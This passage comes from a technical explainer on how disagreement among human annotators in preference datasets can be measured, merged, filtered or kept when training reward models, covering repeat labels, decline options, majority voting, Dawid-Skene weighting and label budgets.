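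In the running example, two annotators disagree 48 percent of the time in all three situations. An annotator who labels the same comparison twice gives different answers 48 percent of the time if everyone wavers, never if the population is divided, and 40 percent of the time if most annotators are guessing.

Both rates have to come from the same pairs and the same kind of annotators. InstructGPT's labelers disagreed with each other 27.4 percent of the time, and participants in the memory study failed to repeat their own choice 32 percent of the time. Putting these two figures into the formula gives a τ of −0.09, which is impossible because a variance can't be negative.

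Asking an annotator to label the same pair twice can't separate noise from indifference. An annotator who wavers evenly between the two responses and one who has no preference will each choose either response with equal probability, both times.

### When a repeated answer misleads

The formula assumes that an annotator's two answers are related only through the annotator's outlook. Annotators who remember and repeat their first answer break this assumption and make disagreement look more persistent than it is. In the example above, suppose that fresh judgments would contradict each other 25 percent of the time, but 40 percent of the annotators repeat what they remember. The observed rate falls to 15 percent, and the formula gives 0.5 when the true τ is 0.3. Leaving more time between the two occasions reduces this error, but it also lets people change their minds, which the formula treats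 as noise.

The time between the two occasions also determines what counts as stable. If an annotator is irritable all afternoon and judges a pair at two o'clock and again at three, the mood affects both answers and adds to τ. If the second judgment comes a week later, the mood affects only the first answer and adds to the noise instead.

Annotators who always click the response on the left cause a different problem, and its size depends on how the interface orders the responses. If the interface picks a random order for each annotator and keeps it for the repeat, left-clickers split evenly between A and B, and each gives the same answer twice. The formula then gives τ = 1, which indicates a perfect and permanent division, even though these annotators haven't read the responses. If the interface always swaps the order for the repeat, left-clickers contradict themselves every time, and τ is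 −1. If it draws a new random order each time, they contradict themselves half the time, and τ is correctly zero. Drawing a new order each time is therefore the best of the three designs for estimating τ, although always swapping the order is better for catching left-clickers.

Even a correct τ includes more than differences in values, because annotators who understand "helpful" differently also add to it.

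Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, proposed a method that avoids most repeats. It needs a dataset that records which two answers came from the same person, but the answers can concern different pairs. They train a model to predict how likely one person is to choose particular responses in both pairs, then give it the same pair twice. They use its prediction in place of a repeated answer to calculate the variance across people in the probability of choosing A. If everyone has a preference, this variance is exactly a quarter of τ.

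This saves a lot of labeling, but if nobody in the dataset has judged the same pair twice, the model has to extrapolate to that case. It can do so for tastes that show up across many pairs, such as a liking for short answers, but it would probably miss a person's reaction that is specific to one pair. Shirali and colleagues tested the method only in a small artificial environment with three types of user, where it brought the trained model closer to the best one for the average user.

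### Letting annotators decline to choose

If the interface lets annotators decline to choose, α is the share who decline, and μ is the share who choose A minus the share who choose B. In the third situation of the running example, 20 percent would choose A, nobody would choose B, and 80 percent would decline.

The option to decline can't replace repeats, because annotators would leave it unused in both a wavering population and a divided one. Saravanan and colleagues proved that repeats identify τ but not α, declining identifies α but not τ, and the two together identify all three numbers. If annotators can also decline when they see a pair again, the data show whether the same people decline each time and whether people who frequently decline lean towards one response when they do choose.

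All this assumes that people decline exactly when they have no preference. But how often they decline also depends on how the interface words the option and how much effort a choice takes. A tired annotator may decline to skip a long pair, and an annotator who thinks the employer wants decisions may avoid declining. An observed α therefore measures how often people decline in one interface.

If annotators can't report having no preference, even μ can be wrong. Forced choices are least misleading when undecided annotators choose at random, but Saravanan and colleagues also examined what happens if these annotators favor one response. Suppose half of all responses to a pair are non-binary, and undecided annotators forced to choose click the longer response 70 percent of the time. This adds 0.5 × (0.7 − 0.3) = 0.2 to the apparent μ. If the people with real preferences are evenly divided, the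 labels will still split 60–40 for the longer response, and the majority label will show a preference that the population doesn't have. A developer who doesn't know how undecided annotators choose can't determine any of the three numbers from forced choices.

People also decline to choose for different reasons. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, distinguish indifference from conflict. In their model, a person has several priorities, and the evidence for each option adds up separately. Someone choosing whether a runaway trolley should hit a plastic bag or an old sandwich is indifferent because they have almost no evidence for either option, while someone choosing between their mother and a thousand strangers is conflicted because they have strong evidence for both. The Bradley-Terry model keeps only the difference between the two sides,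 so it represents both people the same way.

In the running example, an indifferent annotator finds the warm and blunt responses equally good. A conflicted annotator thinks the warm response is kinder and the blunt one more useful, and might prefer a third response that is both. A developer could ignore the pair if annotators are indifferent, but might want to write a better response if they are conflicted. A single "can't choose" button records only the combined number of indifferent and conflicted annotators. Saravanan and colleagues show that two separate buttons, one for ties and one for responses that can't be compared, would identify the share of each.

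Flanigan and Si also simulated how forcing people to answer affects learning. Their simulated people settled conflicts in ways that the learning algorithm didn't model, such as always following one priority or choosing at random. This reduced accuracy severely by some measures and only a little by others. When people could report indecision, the algorithm needed considerably fewer questions, even if one button covered both conflict and indifference. The simulations covered one person at a time, making much simpler decisions than judging a language model's responses.

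Developers who collect ties also need a training method that can use them. The standard loss for direct preference optimization can't, as *TODO* (2024) points out. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) replaces the Bradley-Terry formula with the Davidson model, which adds a probability for a tie. That probability is highest when the two responses have equal scores, so the model treats a tie as indifference even when the annotator was conflicted.

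### Denoise, personalize or query

Saravanan and colleagues turn the numbers into a rule with two thresholds:

1. If α is above its threshold, query further or abstain.
2. Otherwise, if τ is above its threshold, personalize.
3. Otherwise, denoise.

Denoising means treating the disagreement as noise and merging the labels. Personalizing means keeping the disagreement so that a model can serve different people differently. Abstaining means not committing to a preference for this pair.

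"Query" means asking a different kind of question, such as one that lets annotators explain why neither response is better, rather than collecting more of the same labels. Fifty more forced choices would instead improve the estimate of μ, which is rough with only five labels. The rule has no action for rough estimates because it treats the estimates of τ and α as exact.

The rule checks α first because Saravanan and colleagues consider it more cautious to collect better answers before merging or personalizing. The running example supports this order. In the case where most people have no preference, τ is 0.16, because one person in five reliably chooses A and the others don't. The researchers use a threshold of 0.15 in their simulation, so a rule that checked τ first would personalize for a population in which nobody prefers B.

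Both thresholds were chosen by hand, and it is hard to say what a good threshold for τ would be. A perfectly stable minority of 4 percent is enough to raise τ above 0.15, and so is a population in which half the people pick A 70 percent of the time and the other half pick B 70 percent of the time. Personalizing would help a few people a lot in the first case and everyone a little in the second.

The value of μ distinguishes these two cases, but not all cases. If 8 percent of people always choose A, 8 percent always choose B and the rest toss a coin, μ is 0 and τ is 0.16, the same as in the population with the mild 70–30 leanings. Telling these two populations apart would take four answers from each person to the same question. So even someone who knew all three numbers exactly couldn't tell how many people personalization would benefit.

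### How many labels the rule needs

The simplest way to estimate τ is to take the average product of repeated answers and subtract the square of the estimated μ. Random error in the estimated μ makes its square too large on average, so the estimate of τ is too low by an average of (1 − μ²)/n for n single labels. With 512 labels, this bias is negligible. With five labels and a true μ of 0.2, it is 0.19, above the threshold.

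Saravanan and colleagues remove the bias by replacing the square of the estimated μ with (n × that square − 1)/(n − 1). However, the corrected estimate is still very noisy. For a 3–2 split it is −0.2, although μ² can't be negative.

They also calculated how many answers would be enough for the rule to choose the right action for every pair in a dataset. With Q pairs, a permitted chance of error δ, and every τ and α at least Γ away from its threshold, the number per pair is

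c × ln(6Q/δ) / Γ²

where c is 128 for single labels, 32 for repeat pairs (two answers by one annotator) and 2 for answers with an option to decline. For 1,000 preference pairs, a margin of 0.1 and a 5 percent chance of any error, each preference pair needs about 150,000 single labels, 37,000 repeat pairs and 2,300 answers with the option to decline. That makes about 227 million answers for the dataset. At Lambert's estimate of a dollar per preference, they would cost 227 million dollars.

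These numbers are sufficient but not necessary, because they come from a worst-case inequality and guarantee that all 1,000 decisions are right at once. To estimate τ for just one pair to within 0.1 with 95 percent confidence, a developer would need up to about 400 annotators to answer twice, plus a good estimate of μ. That is still far more than the three to five annotators per pair in MultiPref and HelpSteer2. The guarantee also requires that no pair have a τ too close to a threshold. With a threshold of 0.15 and a margin of 0.1, no τ may fall between 0.05 and 0.25, but a real dataset of 1,000 pairs would almost certainly contain some pairs in that range.

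Saravanan and colleagues used smaller budgets in their simulation: 512 single labels per preference pair, between 2 and 64 repeat pairs, and the same number of answers with an option to decline. They created 360 artificial pairs, a third for each action, and gave the three groups the same values of μ. With forced choices alone, the rule did no better than guessing. Adding repeats let it identify the pairs that needed personalizing, but it mixed up the other two groups. Adding the option to decline instead let it identify the pairs that needed a query, but it mixed up the rest. The rule reliably recovered all three actions only when both were added.

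Even the largest budget, 704 answers per preference pair, doesn't remove all errors. The noisy pairs in the simulation had a τ of 0.02. By a rough calculation, random error would lift the estimated τ above 0.15 for more than a quarter of them with 16 repeat pairs, and for about one in seven with 64.

The option to decline is more efficient than repeats. The simulated pairs had an α of either 0.02 or 0.35. With five annotators per pair, a rule of querying whenever at least one declines is right about nine times out of ten for both kinds. Real pairs won't fall into two such distinct groups, but a developer with a small budget would do well to add the option for every pair and use repeats only on a sample.

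The simulation used no human labels, and its data came from the same model that the researchers used to derive the rule. It confirms that the mathematics works when the assumptions hold, but doesn't show how often they hold. The researchers also didn't train a reward model, so it is unknown whether following the rule leads to a better one.

### Pooling similar pairs

A developer can bring the cost of labeling down to an affordable level by estimating the average τ across many pairs. The repeat formula only adds and subtracts rates, so it also works for averages. The average τ is twice the difference between the average rate at which different annotators disagree and the average rate at which an annotator's repeated judgments disagree. Suppose two different annotators judge each of 1,000 pairs, and one annotator judges each pair twice. If the rates are again 40 and 15 percent, the average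 τ is 0.5 with a margin of error of about 0.08, provided that many different annotators take part.

The calculation has to compare answers to the same pair before averaging across pairs. If every annotator wavers, choosing A 80 percent of the time on half the pairs and B 80 percent of the time on the other half, then annotators disagree with each other and with their own repeated answers at the same rate, 32 percent, and τ is zero. A developer who first pooled the labels from all pairs would see a 50–50 split, conclude that annotators disagree with each other half the time, and get a τ of 0.36 even though the annotators don't differ in their preferences.

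An average also can't show which pairs are divided. An average τ of 0.5 could mean every pair is moderately divided, or half the pairs are completely divided and the other half show only noise. To act on the average, the developer has to assume the pooled pairs are alike. That is more plausible for a narrow group, such as pairs that compare a warm response with a blunt one, than for a whole dataset. But a narrow group contains fewer pairs, so each pair needs more answers.

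Variance-component models, a more elaborate way to pool, divide the variation in labels among several sources and estimate the size of each from the whole dataset. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) uses four sources: the difficulty of the item, the annotator's general tendencies, the annotator's own interpretation of the item, and momentary noise such as tiredness. General tendencies and individual interpretations both contribute to τ, but momentary noise doesn't.

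They applied such models to the VariErr inference data, whose annotators later judged the reasons given for each label. When they counted any departure from the consensus as an error, error rates varied much more between items (a standard deviation of 0.74 on the model's scale) than between annotators (0.30) or between the two rounds (0.22). When they counted an error only if annotators later rejected their own reason, error rates varied much more between annotators (1.19) than between items (0.05).

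Neither result shows whether the disagreement was persistent. If people are permanently divided on an item, many of their labels will differ from the consensus, so it is rated as difficult in the first model. The large differences between annotators in the second model show that some people reject their own reasons much more often than others, perhaps because they are more self-critical rather than because they hold different views. Any estimate of how much annotators differ is also very uncertain because there were only four of them.

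Chew and colleagues propose a more direct test, which is to check whether particular annotators consistently accept each other's labels after accounting for difficult items and lenient judges. If they do, the annotators probably form camps with different interpretations. If most of the variation is between items, Chew and colleagues take this as support for a single shared truth.

The second inference is weaker than the first. People can hold stable views without forming camps, for example if each annotator reacts to each item in their own way. A variance-component model can't separate such reactions from momentary noise when every annotator labels an item only once. The model needs repeated answers for the same reason that Saravanan and colleagues do.

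### How much people care

None of these numbers measures how much a choice matters to the person who makes it. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives the example of a chatbot that helps students with college admissions. Most of its users come from wealthy families and would slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a US government grant for students from low-income families. For the poorer users, this information may determine whether they can afford college. If 80 percent of users are wealthy and everyone answers consistently, the labels split 80–20 against mentioning the grant, and repeat labels give a τ of 0.64. Both figures would be the same if the grant mattered only slightly to the poorer users.

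Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that even unlimited comparisons can't, in general, show which response has the higher average value across people. Shirali and colleagues extended this result to people whose answers to the same comparison can vary, under a wide range of assumptions about how they vary. They also proved that, without information linking answers to annotators, the standard kinds of estimator can't recover how much a response's value varies between people.

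To learn more from the labels, a developer has to assume something about how people choose. Shirali and colleagues assume that each type of person follows a known curve, such as the Bradley-Terry formula, so that people who care more choose more consistently. Repeated or linked answers then give some information about how strong preferences are. But a wealthy student who finds the grant information mildly annoying may reject it every time, and a developer relying on this assumption would mistake that consistency for a strong preference.

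Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025) studied the related problem of recovering the different preferences of groups that the data don't label. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) summarizes their argument that two-way choices can mix up the groups' preferences in ways that can't be undone without additional structure. They recommend richer answers, such as rankings. Saravanan and colleagues see repeats as a first step, to establish that a persistent disagreement exists, and rankings as a second, to help work out what each group wants.

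Siththaranjan and colleagues instead changed the reward model so that it gives each response a range of possible scores rather than one, and estimates the width of the range from ordinary comparisons. They tested it on a dataset in which some annotators had chosen the more helpful response and others the less harmful one. The text of the responses explained 89 percent of the variation in scores when they trained the model only on the helpfulness labels, 77 percent when they trained it only on the harmlessness labels, and 53 percent when they combined the two. The drop showed that a factor was missing, although nothing in the training data indicated that there were two criteria.

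This doesn't contradict the limits on forced choices, because the width of the range depends on the shape the researchers assume. With a different shape, the same three figures were 63, 53 and 41 percent. The order is the same, so the method may be useful for comparing datasets, but a single figure means little. The method also doesn't distinguish an annotator's momentary noise from a lasting difference between annotators, so it can't help researchers choose between merging and personalizing.

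Some preferences concern how a system behaves across many users. Flanigan and Si discuss people who want a system to treat groups equally or to spread harm in proportion. For example, someone may want a chatbot to be equally warm to men and women who panic about a presentation, without minding how warm it is. They can't express this preference by choosing between two responses, because the right choice depends on what the chatbot tells everyone else. Flanigan and Si proved that such comparisons can't even reveal whether the strongest preferences of this kind exist, and they suggest asking people to describe what they want the system to do.

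## Merging labels into one

Most preference datasets lack repeated answers and an option to decline, so they don't show why annotators disagree. Developers often merge the labels anyway, commonly by majority vote. This works well when a question has one right answer. Even then, merged labels make preferences look stronger than they are, and a reward model trained on them learns these exaggerated preferences.

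### When a majority finds the right answer

Suppose one of two responses contains an arithmetic mistake, and each annotator has a 70 percent chance of choosing the correct one. A majority of three annotators is right 78 percent of the time, a majority of five 84 percent, and a majority of nine 90 percent. If ties are settled by tossing a coin, adding one annotator to an odd-sized group doesn't improve accuracy. Four annotators, the number MultiPref has for each pair, would therefore be right 78 percent of the time, the same as three.

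These figures apply when there is one right answer, annotators err independently, and each is right more often than not. If the wrong response sounds so convincing that each annotator is right only 40 percent of the time, majority voting lowers accuracy to 32 percent with five annotators and 27 percent with nine.

Shared errors are harder to notice. Suppose annotators are right 80 percent of the time on four fifths of the pairs, but only 30 percent of the time on the rest, where a confident tone hides a mistake. Their average accuracy is 70 percent, but a majority vote of nine is right only about 80 percent of the time, compared with 90 percent if they were 70 percent accurate on every pair. Adding more annotators leaves the figure at about 80 percent.

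Between the warm and the blunt response, the "right" choice can only mean the one most people would make, so a vote estimates which response is more popular. That is a reasonable goal if each person wavers between the two, but more doubtful if different people consistently prefer different responses.

### Weighting annotators by their error rates

A simple vote gives careful and careless annotators the same weight. Dawid and Skene's model, which treats disagreement as error, weights them by how reliable they seem. Nobody knows the true labels or the error rates at the start, so the method estimates them in turns:

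1. Take the majority labels as a first guess at the truth.
2. Estimate how often each annotator departs from the current guess.
3. Recalculate the probability of each possible true label, giving more weight to annotators with low error rates.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates settle.

Suppose annotator 1 currently seems to be right 90 percent of the time, and annotators 2 and 3 60 percent of the time. Annotator 1 chooses A and the other two choose B. The model weights each answer by the annotator's odds of being right, which are 0.9 / 0.1 = 9 for annotator 1 and 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5 for each of the others. The odds in favor of A are 9 / (1.5 × 1.5) = 4, so A has a probability of 80 percent even though B won the vote. Multiplying the odds this way is valid only if annotators err independently, an assumption that *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub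 Repositories* (2026) states when it applies the model to two AI classifiers.

The full model estimates a separate error rate for each true answer, which helps with annotators who always click the left-hand response. They are right whenever the left one is better and wrong otherwise, so the model gives their clicks no weight.

A coherent minority fares badly under this method. Suppose five annotators judge ten pairs and all agree on six. The other four pairs each compare a warm response with a blunt one, and annotators 1, 2 and 3 always choose the warm one while 4 and 5 always choose the blunt one. Judged against the majority labels, annotators 1 to 3 are right on all ten pairs and annotators 4 and 5 on six. Programs usually pull such estimates away from the extremes, for example by adding one imaginary right answer and one imaginary wrong answer per annotator, which gives accuracies of 92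 and 58 percent here. With these accuracies, the probability that the warm response is the true answer is 99.9 percent on each disputed pair. Further rounds barely change this probability, even though the annotators are consistently split 3–2.

The model also gives annotators 4 and 5 less weight on other questions, even though it lowered their weight only because they like blunt answers. Suppose annotators 1, 4 and 5 choose A on a new pair because B contains a factual mistake, which annotators 2 and 3 miss. A wins the vote, but with the same weights the model gives B a probability of 85 percent.

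The outcome also depends on the starting point. If we start from the answers of annotators 4 and 5 instead of the majority, the estimates settle on the blunt response, with a probability of about 97 percent. The solution that favors the warm response fits the data better because it treats two annotators as unreliable instead of three. Items with known answers can anchor the estimates, as 400 human labels did in the GitHub study, but questions of taste have no known answers.

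Related models make different assumptions about error. MACE (Multi-Annotator Competence Estimation) assumes that an annotator either knows the right answer or ignores the item and answers out of habit. This is useful for finding spammers, but it also treats people with unusual tastes as spammers. GLAD, as *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) explains, estimates one ability per annotator and one difficulty per item. It can therefore treat a pair that annotators disagree on as difficult, which may reduce the minority's weight less, but it still assigns the pair one true label.

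*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation* recommends these models when kappa is below 0.4. The advice is for AI annotators, and extending it to human preferences would be risky. MultiPref and HelpSteer2 both had kappas below 0.4 in Zhang and colleagues' analysis, but we can't tell from kappa whether error caused the disagreement.

### Merged labels exaggerate preferences

Suppose nobody is careless and the population isn't divided, but on a certain kind of pair, every annotator chooses A 60 percent of the time. A reward model trained on the individual labels learns a score gap of 0.41, which the Bradley-Terry formula converts back into 60 percent. But a majority of five annotators chooses A 68 percent of the time, so a model trained on majority labels learns a gap of 0.77. A majority of 25 chooses A 85 percent of the time, which gives a gap of 1.71.

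| Chance that one annotator chooses A | Gap from individual labels | Gap from majorities of 5 | Gap from majorities of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.77 | 1.71 |
| 70% | 0.85 | 1.64 | 4.03 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 4.75 | 15.6 |

Real training would stop long before the gap reached 15.6, but it pushes the gap toward that value. As long as the developer merges labels by vote, collecting more of them exaggerates the gap further.

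The better response still gets the higher score in every cell, but the gaps don't all grow by the same factor, so a developer can't correct for the change by rescaling the scores. With individual labels, the gap at 90 percent is about five times the gap at 60 percent, and with majorities of 25 it is about nine times. This changes how the language model trades one kind of improvement against another when it learns from the scores.

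### Using every label to find one answer

*How many labelers do you have?* (Cheng, Asi and Duchi, 2026) shows theoretically how general this effect is. In its model, each item has a list of features, and one true set of weights determines how likely an annotator is to give each answer. Cheng and colleagues estimate the weights by logistic regression, once from all the individual labels and once from majority labels alone. Training a reward model is also logistic regression, on differences in reward, as *From Approximation to Emergence* points out, so the results should carry over to preference data at least roughly, although real reward models are far more complicated.

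The direction of the estimated weights determines which answer the model favors, and their overall size determines how confident it is. Both must be right for the model to be calibrated, meaning that the probability it assigns to an answer matches the share of people who choose that answer.

If the model has the right form, training on individual labels is better than training on majority labels. Individual labels give a calibrated model, while majority labels make the weights too large by a factor that grows with the square root of the number of labels per item. The variance of the error in the weights' direction is inversely proportional to the number of labels per item with individual labels, but only to its square root with majority labels. Going from 1 to 25 labels per item therefore cuts the variance 25-fold with individual labels and about fivefold with majority labels.

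A majority vote loses so much information because 13–12 and 25–0 splits produce the same label. With 25 annotators, the outcome is almost certain on all but the closest items, so only those items help locate the boundary between the two answers.

Cheng and colleagues proved that no method can improve at a faster rate from majority labels alone. Nor can any method recover the right level of confidence from them without knowing how many annotators voted and what curve their choices follow. For example, if the majority favors A about 84 percent of the time on some kind of pair, there may be five annotators who each choose A 70 percent of the time, or 25 who each choose it a little under 60 percent of the time. If a developer publishes only the majority labels, others can't correct the exaggerated confidence.

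Majority labels hold up better when the model is wrong, for instance because annotators' choices don't follow the assumed curve. Extra labels per item then eventually stop improving the direction estimated from individual labels, because measuring the percentages more precisely doesn't fix a curve that misfits them. The estimate from majority labels keeps improving with the square root of the number of labels per item, because it only requires that annotators lean towards the right answer. Training on majority labels still produces an overconfident model, though. Cheng and colleagues also describe how to get the faster rate when annotators differ in skill, by first estimating each annotator's reliability and then training on all the labels with those estimates.

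The results showing that majority labels are robust assume that all annotators share the same weights, so people may differ in reliability but not in what they want. These results therefore don't support merging the labels of a divided population, because two camps with opposite tastes would have different weights.

Their experiments used pictures. On 108 photographs of two similar species of blue bird, each with 39 labels, training on individual labels gave more accurate and better calibrated predictions than training on majority labels. On CIFAR-10H, a set of 10,000 small photographs with about 50 labels each, the two methods performed about the same, since annotators were unanimous on more than 80 percent of the images. Training on individual labels did better on the 441 images where at most 90 percent of annotators agreed. In a simulation with neural networks as annotators, Dawid-Skene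 and GLAD beat the majority vote, and training on their estimated probabilities worked better than training on their single best labels. Training on individual labels worked better than all of these, but in that simulation the researchers had given the model the right form.

### When merging gives better results

Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2022) arrive at a different rule in *To Aggregate or Not?*: keep labels separate when annotators are few or make many errors, and merge them otherwise. Their theory assumes that each item has a true label and that annotators' error rates depend on the item's class but not its difficulty. They compare upper limits on each approach's error rather than the errors themselves. The rule held in their tests on photographs with simulated labeling errors.

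The tests with human labels support only half of this claim. On CIFAR-10N, with three labels per image and 18 percent of labels wrong, standard training reached 89.8 percent accuracy with separate labels and 89.5 percent with majority labels. The difference across three training methods was far from significant (p = 0.71), but the paper reads its p-values backwards and counts this as a win for separate labels. On CIFAR-10H, where fewer than 10 percent of labels were wrong, merging 49 labels per image gave accuracy about one to two points higher than keeping them separate, and this difference was significant.

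Wei and colleagues also report an exception. Merging tended to work better on two medical and financial datasets with two possible answers, which they attribute to votes removing errors more effectively when there are only two options. A preference pair usually has two options as well, so when it has three to five noisy labels, the exception favors merging even though the rule favors separate labels.

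Cheng and colleagues find that the advantage of individual labels shrinks as the problem gets noisier, while Wei and colleagues find that it grows, probably because they mean different things by noise. In Cheng and colleagues' model, annotators split on an item because it is a close call, so the margin of the vote contains information that merging discards. In Wei and colleagues' theory, the margin is mostly due to chance, and a vote among enough annotators almost always gives the correct label.

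Preferences are probably closer to Cheng and colleagues' description. In the memory study, people repeated strong preferences more often than slight ones, although the sample was small. A reward model also has to learn how strongly people prefer a response, not only which one they prefer. Calibration is therefore a good reason to train on individual labels, even for a developer who believes that each pair has one right answer. The gain in accuracy is uncertain.

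### Keeping labels without believing in several answers

Whether to keep the raw labels is a separate decision from whether to accept several answers as legitimate. Cheng and colleagues keep every label but assume a single true answer. Dawid and Skene's method requires records of who gave which answer to find one true label, and some later models use the same kind of records to infer one true answer per group.

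Training on three labels for A and two for B is equivalent to training on a soft label of 0.6 for A, because the average loss is the same. One developer may take the 0.6 to mean that people legitimately differ, and another may take it to mean that A is right but hard to recognize, but both get the same reward model. A developer who accepts both answers as legitimate may still have only one label per pair.

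Keeping the raw labels requires little more than storage. It is harder to decide how many answers are legitimate, because that requires evidence about why people disagree and a view about whom the model should serve.

### Dropping disputed pairs

Many developers remove disputed pairs instead of settling them. In *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) left about half of all annotations out of the dataset. Three annotators scored each response, and two more were added when the helpfulness scores differed by more than two points on the five-point scale. The average of 3.41 annotators implies that this happened for about a fifth of the samples. The team kept the scores of the three annotators who agreed most, and their contractor removed people who consistently disagreed with others. Finally, the team dropped the roughly 10 percent of samples whose remaining scores still differed by more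 than two points.

The weighted kappa for helpfulness rose from 0.465 to 0.706 during collection, and to 0.791 after the final filter. Some of the rise may reflect better labels, because the team also clarified its guidelines. But keeping only the most similar answers raises kappa even if the labels don't improve. If five people each toss a coin to choose between A and B, at least three of them will always agree, so the three most similar answers will match even though all five were random. A five-point scale weakens this effect but doesn't remove it.

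*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), the successor dataset, applies similar rules to direct comparisons. Annotators choose a number from −3 (A is much better) to 3 (B is much better), without a zero. Suppose three of five annotators choose −2, preferring the warm response, and two choose 2, preferring the blunt one. The rules keep only the three identical scores, so the dataset records a unanimous preference for warmth. If only three people from the same population had judged the pair and split 2–1, the four-point difference would have removed the pair from the dataset.

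The researchers explain that large disagreement suggests either that the task is too subjective or that annotators missed something important. The filter removes pairs in both cases, though a developer might want to keep the subjective pairs and correct the others. It also removes any pair that receives even one vote for "neither response is valid", which discards much of the evidence about non-binary responses. Pairs whose average rounds to a tie remain in the published data, but the researchers don't train their reward models on them.

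A reward model trained without close calls has little chance to learn to recognize them. *HPSv3* (2025), a project on image preferences, collected 9 to 19 judgments per pair for much of its data and trained only on those pairs with a confidence level above 95 percent. If that level is the share of annotators who agreed, the model should score the two images in every such pair at least 2.9 apart. Filtering then encourages overconfidence much as voting does.

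The filtered data can still be useful. With the same base model, a reward model trained on HelpSteer2 scored 88.8 percent on a standard benchmark, compared with 79.1 percent for one trained on the older Open Assistant data. But the datasets also differ in their prompts, responses and annotators, and the HelpSteer2 paper reports no comparison with an unfiltered version. Each benchmark item also has one response marked as better, so the benchmark can't measure what a model loses by never seeing legitimate disagreement.

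Developers filter test data too. For *DeepResearch RewardBench* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), AI judges scored research reports against detailed criteria, and human experts then removed the items where they completely disagreed with the AI's assessment. This probably removed some bad labels, but it also removed the cases that would best show where AI judges and people disagree, so a high score on the benchmark is weak evidence of performance on those cases.

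Fleisig and colleagues recommend screening annotators by checking whether they agree with themselves, or by having them pass several rounds of qualification tasks, rather than by measuring how often they disagree with others. This would keep annotators 4 and 5 in the earlier example, who answer differently from the majority but are perfectly consistent, although it would also keep anyone who consistently follows a shortcut.

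### Adjudication and discussion

In adjudication, a trusted annotator decides the disputed items. *HQP* (2023), which introduced a dataset of online propaganda, sent each disputed post to one of its top 25 annotators. It chose them for agreeing with other annotators and for doing well on posts that the research team had labeled itself.

Adjudication can help if there is a right answer. When annotators who are right 70 percent of the time split 3–2, the majority has only a 70 percent chance of being right, because two votes on each side cancel out and leave one. An adjudicator who is right 90 percent of the time even on such hard items would do much better. On a question of taste, the adjudicator only adds another preference, which replaces all the others. The labels on disputed items then reflect the tastes of a small group, and selecting that group for agreement makes a minority view less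 likely to survive.

Discussion can correct mistakes that a vote would preserve, because one person can point out a fact that the others missed. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) used discussion when recording what research papers report about their annotators. Two people coded each annotation task independently and discussed their disagreements, and a third decided the cases they couldn't resolve. Before discussion, agreement was high on explicit facts such as pay (alpha above 0.8) but lower on matters that required interpretation, with an average of 0.585. This work is well suited to merging because a paper either states what it paid its annotators or doesn't, so discussion should bring the labels closer to the truth.

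Even there, the researchers dropped 20 of their 61 papers because they couldn't agree on how many annotation tasks a paper contained or because its structure was too complex. Their reference set is therefore easier than the literature it represents. They also used an AI model to examine 2,667 annotation tasks in 1,603 other papers, and found that researchers often don't report adjudication. Readers then can't tell whether a label records independent agreement, a compromise or one person's decision.

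When annotators discuss a matter of preference, they may end up agreeing because someone gives in. Their final labels are also no longer independent, so five annotators who agree after discussion provide less evidence than five who reached the same answer separately. A developer who saves the labels from before the discussion can at least see which annotators changed their answers.

Some developers send disputed items to new annotators instead. *Efficient Annotator Reliability Assessment with EffiARA* (2025) describes software that can repeat this until the labels reach a desired level of agreement. Such a stopping rule can create a false consensus. If a developer keeps collecting labels until one response leads by three votes, an evenly divided population will produce that lead after nine labels on average, and each response will win half the time. The software does keep every annotator's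 identity with their labels, so a later user can still find the division.

Annotators can also discuss the rules rather than individual items. *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (2026) used about 50 trial items to find gaps in its guidelines and revised them before five people labeled each item independently. It argues that the remaining disagreement doesn't come from unclear guidelines, since the five annotators gave five different labels only about 1 percent of the time. That is weak evidence, because five people choosing at random among five labels would all differ only 4 percent of the time. An instruction with two plausible readings would also split annotators into two groups, which this figure doesn't count.

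## Collecting more labels

A developer with conflicting labels for a pair can collect more before deciding whether to merge them. More labels reduce sampling error, the difference between the answers of the few people who judged the pair and the answers the whole population would give. They don't make an ambiguous task clearer, and a developer can't use them to distinguish response noise from persistent disagreement unless some annotators judge the same pair again.

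### How misleading a small panel can be

Suppose 70 percent of people prefer response A and 30 percent prefer response B. Four annotators, the number MultiPref has for each pair, will all choose the same response about 25 percent of the time (0.7⁴ + 0.3⁴), making the pair look uncontroversial.

A close vote can also come from a pair on which most people agree. If 90 percent of people prefer A, five annotators will still split 3–2 about 8 percent of the time. If four fifths of the pairs in a dataset are 90–10 and the rest are evenly divided, about a third of the 3–2 splits will come from the 90–10 pairs.

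Estimating the share of people who prefer A to within 10 percentage points, with 95 percent confidence, takes about 96 labels (1.96² × 0.25 / 0.1²). Five labels have a margin of error of about 44 points, and 20 labels about 22. Halving the margin takes four times as many labels. At Lambert's estimate of a dollar per preference, 96 labels on one pair cost 96 dollars. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) puts its cost lower, at 10 to 70 cents per annotated pair, but even at those prices few developers could afford 96 labels on every pair.

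### Building a stopping rule

A developer who only needs to know which response most people prefer often needs fewer labels. Suppose that, before seeing any labels, we treat every share of people who prefer A, from 0 to 100 percent, as equally likely. After a votes for A and b votes for B, the probability that most people prefer A equals the probability of getting at most a heads in a + b + 1 tosses of a fair coin. For a 3–2 split, this is the probability of at most three heads in six tosses, which is 42/64, or about 66 percent. A 12–8 split has the same share of votes for A but gives 81 percent, and a 4–0 split gives 97 percent.

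This suggests a simple rule. Ask one annotator at a time, and stop when the probability that one response has the majority reaches 95 percent. The rule stops at 4–0, 6–1 or 8–2, for example, and after 20 labels it requires at least 14–6. If we also set a limit of 20 labels, after which the pair counts as undecided, the rule gives these results:

| People who prefer A | Rule picks A | Rule picks B | Undecided | Average labels |
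|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | over 99% | under 1% | under 1% | 5.6 |
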